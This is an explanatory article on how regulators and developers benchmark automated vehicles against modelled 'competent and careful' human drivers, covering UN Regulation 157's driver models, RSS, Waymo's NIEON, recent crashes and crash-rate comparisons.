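A car drifting sideways towards the modelled driver's lane at 0.3 m/s needs 1.58 seconds to reach the line. The modelled driver can start braking after 1.15 seconds, when the car is still 0.13 metres short of the line. At 1.0 m/s, the car is already about 0.68 metres over the line when the braking starts. If both cars are equally wide and started in the middle of their lanes, the drifting car enters the other car's path 0.18 seconds later, long before the brakes reach full force. At any sideways speed above 0.41 m/s, the modelled driver starts braking only after the car has crossed the line.

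Adjusting the wandering zone can't fix this. To react to the faster car before it crosses the line, the modelled driver would have to notice it 1.15 metres from the line. A car in the middle of its lane is only 0.85 metres from it, so even a zone of zero width would be too wide. Cutting the reaction time to less than 0.48 seconds would work, but the modelled driver would then respond just as quickly to every slow drift.

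Real drivers react sooner in more urgent rear-end conflicts, and Olleja and colleagues think it reasonable to assume the same for cut-ins. The model has no term for urgency, so it is misspecified in the sense used for Boltzmann models, although it does not assume rational choice.

The reaction time also determines which crashes an assessor excuses. Suppose the car that cuts in at 1.0 m/s is travelling 10 m/s slower than the modelled driver. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the modelled driver brakes and by another 9.5 metres before the speeds match. If the gap is less than 21 metres when the car leaves the wandering zone, the modelled driver crashes. A driver who reacted half a second sooner would need only 16 metres. At gaps between 16 and 21 metres, an assessor using the model would class a crash as unpreventable even though the faster-reacting driver would have avoided it.

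The 2-second rule causes a separate problem at high closing speeds. A driver who waits until the time to collision (TTC) falls to 2 seconds can't brake in time if the closing speed is above about 26 m/s. This happens, for instance, when a car doing 130 km/h comes up behind one that pulls out at 35 km/h.

### A driver who anticipates

The second model in the regulation, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), can slow down before there is an emergency. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this situation is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value anywhere between 0 and 1.

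The modelled driver first checks whether the other car's predicted sideways and lengthwise movements could bring the two cars into conflict. If so, the model calculates two values. The proactive value rises when the driver is no longer driving defensively enough, and the critical value rises when a crash is imminent. While the critical value is zero, the driver brakes in proportion to the proactive value, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a proactive value of 0.25 produces braking of 1 m/s². Once the critical value is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

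The FSM's hardest braking is weaker than the first model's, but this makes little difference. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the weaker braking adds about 1.2 metres to the distance needed, which the driver makes up for by braking 0.12 seconds earlier.

The two models differ more fundamentally in what they count as "careful" driving. The first describes only how quickly and how hard a driver reacts. The FSM also describes how much a driver slows down to avoid a danger that may never arise, which depends on the driver's goals as well as on skill. Regulation No. 157 requires automated systems to anticipate vehicles that are about to cut in, but the first model, which is meant to be used to assess those systems, cannot do this.

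### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A third candidate came from industry. Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017 as a set of rules for automated cars. Its best-known rule gives the minimum safe distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

The following car travels at speed v and the car in front at speed u. The following driver takes time ρ to respond, during which their car may still accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking the car in front could use. If the calculated distance is negative, no distance is needed.

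In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², a following car that responded instantly needed a gap of 8.3 metres. If it takes 1 second to respond and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that second, the safe distance becomes 36.3 metres. If the modeller also assumes that the car in front can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the distance falls to 28 metres.

Similar rules define safe distances to the side. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in too closely is responsible for the danger, and the other driver must brake at a rate of at least b within the response time. RSS can therefore serve as a reference driver, and a reviewer can check every step of its arithmetic. But its safe distances depend on assumed values for how quickly people respond and how hard they brake.

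In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared RSS and the FSM with the two models then in the regulation. They point out that a driver in RSS or either of those two models does nothing or brakes fully, so all three leave out the defensive driver, who eases off early to avoid an emergency. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of situations that counted as unpreventable, and the FSM did best at classifying situations from real traffic. Their results led to the FSM's inclusion in a proposal to amend the regulation.

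Mattas and colleagues had developed the FSM themselves, which is a reason for an independent check. Their data also came from the highD recordings of everyday motorway driving. Because crashes are so rare in everyday traffic, such recordings can show that a model crashes where people don't, but they can hardly show that it avoids crashes no person could have avoided.

The recordings showed a possible weakness of the FSM. Olleja and colleagues report that it often braked for cars in the next lane that never crossed the line.

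### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested the regulation's two current models on the situations they were meant for. They used data from SHRP2, a study in which more than 3,000 volunteers in six regions of the United States drove with cameras and a front radar in their cars over two years. A search found 685 dangerous cut-ins, three of which ended in a crash. An earlier student project had reviewed the first 209 near-crashes with usable data and kept 51. Olleja and colleagues excluded another 13, mostly because the video was poor or the other car was hidden from view.

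They used counterfactual simulation, which replays a real event but replaces one driver's response with a model's. For each of the remaining 38 near-crashes, they reconstructed the other car's path by marking its position in the video. They then removed the human driver's braking, kept that driver's car at a constant speed from where the braking had begun, and let each model brake when its rules required it. The other car always repeated its original movements.

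Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The other 14 provide some information about when the models brake, but none about whether they can prevent a crash.

| | Human drivers | First model | FSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the intruder was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
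| Median position of the intruder when braking began | 0.23 m short of the line | 0.24 m over it | 0.30 m short of it |

The first model braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. It did not brake in the other four events, usually because the TTC never fell below 2 seconds after its reaction time had passed. None of those four ended in a crash. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast, the situation in which the model's fixed reaction time causes the most trouble.

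The FSM braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 events. In five it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful, and that the FSM may be too careful.

The differences in timing are unlikely to be due to chance, but the crash figures are much less certain. Three crashes in the 24 events where a crash was possible is a rate of 13%, but the true rate for events like these could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The FSM had no crashes in 24 events, but its true rate could be as high as 12%.

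### Whether the human drivers were a fair comparison

Olleja and colleagues chose only events in which the human driver had avoided a crash, which makes any model look worse by comparison. This selection can explain little of the gap between the models and the human drivers, though, because only three of the original 685 events were crashes.

Other choices affect how good these drivers were:

- SHRP2 mostly detected near-crashes by harsh braking or swerving. It therefore missed drivers who slowed down gently in good time, and also drivers who never noticed the danger and were lucky.
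- Two-thirds of the drivers in the 38 events were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed drivers in the United States. Younger drivers tend to be slower to spot hazards.
- The student project had removed cut-ins that did not look very dangerous, which probably favoured riskier drivers.
- It had also removed events in which distraction played a part, which favoured safer ones. Distraction had contributed to only 6.3% of the 685 events.

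Olleja and colleagues are not certain of the direction of the overall bias, but they believe the drivers were about average or somewhat worse. If so, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than these drivers did. This strengthens the case against the first model, which braked even later than they did. The FSM becomes easier to defend, because some of its early braking may be what a careful driver would do, although braking for a car two lanes away is harder to justify.

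Neither model simulates steering, and the student project had excluded drivers who swerved instead of braking. These 38 events therefore can't show how often the models would classify a crash as unavoidable when a good driver would have avoided it by steering.

The study also used American cut-ins, while the regulation applies mainly elsewhere, and it did not test the other two situations the models cover. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as how soon the other car will enter the lane. They also suggest considering the approach of Waymo's reference driver, which responds to surprise.

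### What a wrong benchmark does to an approval

The first model crashed in three events where neither the FSM nor the human drivers did. An assessor using the first model would class a crash in those events as unpreventable, while one using the FSM would class it as preventable.

An automated car that reacts as late as the first model can therefore pass the comparison even if it crashes in situations where ordinary drivers would not.

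A benchmark that anticipates too much has the opposite flaw. Olleja and colleagues give the example of a driver who drifts slightly towards the next lane, as people often do, and abruptly changes lane a second or two later. The FSM may have been braking since the first drift. After two seconds of braking at 1 m/s², the modelled driver's car is 2 m/s slower and has 2 metres more room than without braking. It may then avoid a crash that a careful human who had sensibly ignored the drift could not, so an automated system would have to outperform that human to pass.

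Many people would welcome a stricter standard for machines, and its drawbacks may be smaller than they look. An automated system has to avoid the crash, but it doesn't have to do so the way the FSM does. In the earlier example, a system that can brake 0.3 seconds after the other car leaves the wandering zone needs a gap of 12.5 metres instead of 21, and it doesn't brake for harmless drift. The strict benchmark does harm if developers meet it by imitating the FSM. Olleja and colleagues warn that such a car would annoy its passengers and brake in ways that surrounding drivers would find hard to predict.

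### Probabilities instead of verdicts

De Gelder and Op den Camp, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, replace the yes-or-no verdict with probabilities. They used 63 hours of recorded driving to decide which situations are foreseeable, finding limits that a driver has less than a 1% chance of exceeding in an hour. The limits were a deceleration of 5.47 m/s² for a braking car in front and a gap of 0.81 metres for a cut-in.

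If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour, about 100 of them will still meet a cut-in closer than the limit. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that a large fleet may need a much lower threshold and that applying it would take more data.

To decide what is preventable, they simulated a "skilled and attentive" driver many times, using a variant of the IDM with a reaction time and a limit on braking, and counted the crashes. The simulated driver crashed in about one in 4,100 situations where the car in front braked and one in 310 cut-ins. At that rate, someone who met one cut-in a day would crash about every ten months, so the model is almost certainly much worse than a skilled driver. The researchers present the case study as a proof of concept and say that the answer depends strongly on the chosen driver model. Estimating a probability is more informative than giving a verdict, but requires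 just as good a model.

### "Competent and careful" in law

The newest international rules rely less on any particular driver model. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for Regulation No. 157, voted for No. 185, a much broader regulation on automated driving systems. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, including fully driverless ones.

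The regulation won't be in force at the end of 2026, and the earliest likely date is the end of January 2027. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), however, reported that it would enter into force in about a month.

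Regulation No. 185 requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, but it treats this requirement as a "general concept". According to a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation relies more on manufacturers' safety management, their safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

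UN working groups are still drafting guidance on how to apply the standard. A proposed text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would achieve. The manufacturer could use a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour directly, or combine the two, and the text would not favour any of these approaches in advance. Manufacturers that use data on human drivers would have to select and interpret it appropriately, so the problems with the SHRP2 sample would be relevant.

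The guidance was still in draft in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the World Forum expects to discuss it in November and vote on it in March. Even if adopted, it would add no new requirements to the regulation. The proposed approach therefore prescribes no driver model, and a manufacturer that chooses a weak one will have to defend it in its safety case.

### The standard in the United Kingdom

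In the United Kingdom, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport published a draft of these principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) in June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

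The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, no higher. The department argues that this is already above the average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. It also argues that nobody has given a measurable definition of a higher standard. That is a fair point, but "careful and competent" has much the same problem, since the department's own call for evidence produced no clear definition of it.

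The draft contains neither a driver model nor a numerical target. The department considered a target such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but expects early British fleets to be too small to provide statistically meaningful evidence. Instead, the draft lists behaviours, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting safely with other road users and adapting to the conditions. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach to automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

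Assessing a car's behaviour can cover what the models in Regulation No. 157 leave out, such as how the car responds to pedestrians. It works less well for rare emergencies, because an examiner could watch a car for weeks without seeing another vehicle cut in at 1.0 m/s from 15 metres ahead. A developer can create that situation in simulation or on a test track, but if the car crashes, someone must still judge whether a careful driver would have done better.

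The Department for Transport believes that automated vehicles that show the right behaviours will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers, and the government will have to check this every year once the vehicles are on the road. According to the department's summary of responses to its call for evidence (2026), some respondents objected that human drivers are an unambitious benchmark and that there is no practical, proven method for comparing automated vehicles with them on a large scale.

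The draft restricts how a developer may make such a comparison. Data on human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A reference driver fitted to the 38 American near-crashes would probably not meet these conditions.

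## Deployed vehicles and comparisons with a modelled human driver

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and judges their emergency responses against its own model of a human driver, called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) presented it as an ideal state for a human driver. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level, because everyone looks away from the road at times.

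### How NIEON responds

The first model in Regulation No. 157 takes equally long to react to every cut-in. NIEON reacts sooner when a conflict builds up quickly.

Response times in real traffic are hard to define because often no single moment starts the clock. A car in front may slow gently for a while before it brakes hard. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) treats a response as the result of surprising evidence that accumulates until the driver acts. NIEON uses a simple version of this idea. Its ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to, roughly, the point where the danger is plain, and the response follows a straight line:

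response time = c + m × ramp-up time

Waymo fitted the line to human drivers who were looking at the road when the conflict began. With a made-up intercept of c = 0.4 seconds and slope of m = 0.5, the modelled driver responds after 0.5 seconds to a pedestrian who emerges within 0.2 seconds, and after 1.4 seconds to a car that takes 2 seconds to drift across.

The intercept, c, sets how strict the benchmark is. Lowering it by 0.1 seconds makes every modelled response 0.1 seconds faster, which Kusano and colleagues compare to choosing a different percentile of the human population. Waymo uses a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so its software has to beat a faster modelled driver where injuries are likely to be worse.

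Waymo's NIEON model of a human driver has no utilities and no rationality parameter β. Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever result is best. A human has to choose between these before knowing the outcome, so in this one respect NIEON does better than a perfectly rational driver could. That makes it harder to beat than a reference driver that can only brake.

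### NIEON as a pass mark

New Waymo software has to match NIEON before it drives without a human at the wheel. Engineers test both in the same simulated emergencies, each started by another road user, for example by running a red light. Most of the simulations use sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track, so they include real sensor noise.

The scenarios fall into groups by type of conflict and type of road user. In each group, the software must have no more collisions than NIEON, both in total and among those with a substantial risk of serious injury. A risk is substantial if it is at least 1.5% for a child on foot, 5% for collisions between vehicles, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

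The test compares totals, so software can pass even if it crashes in scenarios where NIEON would not. If NIEON crashes in 20 of the 100 scenarios in a group, software that crashes in 20 of the others does equally well. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require software to beat NIEON in every scenario, partly because of NIEON's hindsight. That is reasonable, but it makes a pass weak evidence about whether an attentive human could have avoided any particular crash.

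The test can't produce a crash rate either, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur. Engineers add scenarios until the test gives different results for a slightly faster NIEON and a slightly slower one, and they see little use in scenarios that are trivially easy or impossible. Waymo also sets the difficulty of its own test by choosing the intercepts, and Kusano and colleagues report that the company keeps tightening them.

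### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Kusano and colleagues cite results from real fatal crashes to argue that NIEON is a demanding benchmark. Waymo researchers had reconstructed the crashes and substituted NIEON for the driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising move. This substitution reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

The original 2022 study, by Scanlon and others at Waymo, also reported that NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the injury risk by 93%. The two collision figures equal 5/8 and 6/8, so the sample was probably small and the difference may be only one or two crashes.

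The 84% also needs careful interpretation because these reconstructions, unlike the near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues replayed, include only events in which the human driver crashed. The figure compares an attentive driver with drivers who had already failed, and even an average driver would avoid some of these crashes on a second try. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between NIEON and the software, because both faced the same crashes.

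A later paper on such reconstructions, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), distinguishes between preventing a collision by staying out of the conflict and preventing one by responding well once in it. The study measured only responses within a conflict.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned, now empty, into a side street where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car and hurried between it and the large SUV in front to cross the road. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026),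 a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the company's car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed, so both figures depend on Waymo's account.

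Suppose that both drivers brake at a constant 7 m/s². Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The claim therefore implies that the modelled human started braking 2.3 metres further on, or 0.3 seconds later. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner than an attentive person.

The 14 mph figure is sensitive to this delay. If the human braked 0.2 seconds after the car instead of 0.3, the impact would be at 12 mph, and with a delay of 0.4 seconds it would be at 16 mph. A small change to NIEON's intercept would therefore have changed the figure. Waymo's post doesn't give the response time or the braking force that the model used.

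The approach speed matters even more. The following results assume the same braking, and that each driver was as far from the girl as the real car was when it began to brake:

| Driver | Approach speed | Start of braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 17 mph | same as the real car | hits at 6 mph |
| Waymo car | 15 mph | same as the real car | stops 0.4 m short |
| Attentive human | 25 mph | 0.3 s later | hits at about 25 mph |
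| Attentive human | 17 mph | 0.3 s later | hits at 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | 0.3 s later | hits at 11 mph |
| Attentive human | 10 mph | 0.3 s later | stops 0.8 m short |

A human driver who reacts more slowly but approaches at 10 mph would avoid the collision that the automated car had after approaching at 17 mph. The automated car would also have stopped in time from any speed below about 16 mph, and this holds for any constant rate of braking. These calculations illustrate the effect of approach speed but do not reconstruct the collision, because a slower car would have reached that spot later, when the girl might have been further across or already gone.

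### Whether 17 mph was too fast

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation five days after the collision. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA says it will investigate whether the car used "appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time and children were nearby. It also plans to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools and whether it keeps to speed limits.

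Waymo's comparison doesn't test whether the car was cautious enough, because it apparently starts when the girl appears and gives the modelled human the same speed as the automated car. Wang and colleagues interpret "careful" as recognising risk in good time and "competent" as skill in an emergency. NIEON tests competence in this sense. A careful driver might have seen a line of cars outside a school, expected a child to come out from between them, and slowed down before the girl appeared.

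Waymo still has a good defence of its car's emergency response and a partial defence of its speed. The speed limit was 25 mph, and an attentive human driving at that limit would have had almost no time to brake. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo cars obey the limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have caused a much worse collision. He also criticised the company for not being open enough with its data.

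The car may have been speeding shortly before the crash, but its speed of 17 mph before braking doesn't show that it was. Local critics doubted that it had obeyed the limit, and Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that it had probably been speeding because a 15 mph zone ended just before the crash site. The NTSB puts the end of that zone about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. A car leaving the zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph before braking with a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s².

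In September 2026, the NTSB still listed every aspect of the crash as under investigation and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA's investigation opened at the preliminary stage, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* later mentioned it without reporting an outcome.

Waymo has since extended its reference driver in the direction the critics wanted. In June 2026, it introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which builds on the active-inference model that Schumann and colleagues tested (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly describes when a person reacts. According to Waymo, ReD also selects an evasive manoeuvre and can show how a competent driver avoids conflicts altogether. Outsiders can test parts of this claim because the research code is available for non-commercial use.

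As with the FSM, however, ReD's anticipation depends on beliefs and goals as well as skill. How much it slows down beside a queue of cars will depend on the probability it assigns to a hidden child and on how it weighs delay against the risk of hitting one. Measuring response times cannot determine either.

### Vehicles that mispredicted another driver

In the Santa Monica crash, the girl appeared so late that predicting her next step would not have helped much. In other crashes, the software detected another driver early enough but incorrectly predicted what the driver would do.

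On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, pulled towards the kerb to turn right, but sandbags blocked its way. It waited for some traffic to pass, then moved back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of a bus travelling at about 15 mph. Google said in its monthly report that the car had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield, because the car was ahead of it. The test driver had expected the same. Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

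This is the most informative of the public accounts, but it still doesn't show which assumption failed. The software may have given too little weight to a bus driver's preference to keep moving. It may have treated the bus driver as expecting the car to move, when the driver probably expected it to stay put. Or its estimate of how often drivers yield may have been right for cars and wrong for buses. Google's correction is consistent with all three explanations. The encounter also resembles the game in which each driver prefers to go first, so both sides could have reasoned well and still collided. The human test driver made the same prediction as the software, so the error was not unique to the software.

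On 3 June 2022, a car operated by Cruise, which then ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, was turning left across oncoming traffic. An approaching car was in a right-turn lane and well above the speed limit, and Cruise's software predicted that it would turn. The approaching car went straight and hit the Cruise car. Cruise recalled the software in 80 vehicles and told NHTSA in its recall report that the software could predict another vehicle's path incorrectly or react too little to a sudden change of path.

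The software seems to have relied on the other driver obeying the lane markings. This is an assumption about whether people follow rules, not about how well they pursue their goals. Human drivers make it too, and Schumann and colleagues had to build it into their model to reproduce human crashes. In the terms used for merging, the other driver's behaviour had two possible modes, and the software gave too little weight to the one that happened.

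Waymo's recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned cars that failed to follow a rule or recognise a closed road, rather than cars that wrongly forecast what another driver would do. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass school buses with flashing red lights after first slowing or stopping. NHTSA later opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had on record occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) covers one of the incidents, which occurred in Austin in January 2026. A letter from NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems in June 2026 because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways.

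### What the reports leave out

A recall notice must describe the defect and the risk, so it usually records what the car did, not what its software predicted. Cruise's report was unusual in mentioning prediction. Neither it nor Google's report specified whether the predictor used utilities, a fitted β, a neural network or hand-written rules.

In its Santa Monica investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo for videos synchronised with the paths the software had planned and the trajectories it had predicted for other road users. It also asked for the measures Waymo uses to judge its prediction performance. The public copy of Waymo's reply repeats these requests but leaves the answers blank.

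Even a full answer might not show that a rationality assumption was at fault. Suppose a predictor gives a bus driver a 98% chance of yielding and the driver keeps going. Even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated, this will happen in about two of every hundred such encounters. If a crash results, it may be the planner's fault for accepting a 2% risk. To show that the 98% was wrong, an investigator would need the predictions from many similar encounters, including all those in which nothing happened.

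Even then, the error could have arisen because the predictor assumed the wrong goals, assumed too much rationality, relied on a rule that people break, or was based on recordings with too few buses. An investigator could only tell these causes apart by changing one assumption at a time and rerunning the predictor, as Schumann and colleagues did with their reduced models. Public crash reports contain no such tests, so the scarcity of crashes officially blamed on a rationality assumption is weak evidence that the assumption is harmless.

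### Crash rates per mile

A developer can avoid all of these questions by counting crashes. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, the company reports:

| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% |
| Airbag deployed | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 82% |

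The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. They don't depend on a model of how people choose, and they reflect the benefit of approaching hazards slowly, which NIEON leaves out. If Waymo's cars regularly mispredicted other drivers with serious results, the effect should appear in these counts.

The difficulty is finding comparable human driving. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on quiet streets and five on busy ones, and drive the same number of miles on each. They average three crashes per million miles. A fleet that is exactly as safe on each kind of street, but does 80% of its driving on quiet ones, averages 1.8 and appears 40% safer. Comparing the fleet with human drivers in the same cities removes only part of this problem, because taxis and private cars use different streets at different hours.

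Still, differences in exposure would have to be extreme to explain reductions of 82% and 94%. In the example, even a fleet that never left the quiet streets would appear only 67% safer. Some errors also bias the comparison against Waymo. Kusano and colleagues note that human crash databases miss certain kinds of collision, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo reports that no comparable human figures are available for collisions that change a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

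The company made these calculations itself, so independent ones would be useful. But the figures are strong evidence that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on similar roads. They are weaker evidence about deaths alone, because 220 million miles is about a nineteenth of the distance in the German calculation about fatal accidents. Wang and colleagues add that the German distance would grow if the statistics left out drivers who are not careful and competent. The human average includes those drivers, so a car could beat it without meeting the legal standard.

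An overall rate is also weak evidence about any one kind of encounter. KQED reported that the Santa Monica collision was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child, according to federal records. With only two events, the long-run average number of such collisions for the same amount of driving could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7. A fault that appears only beside a line of cars outside a school could persist for years without noticeably changing the overall rate.
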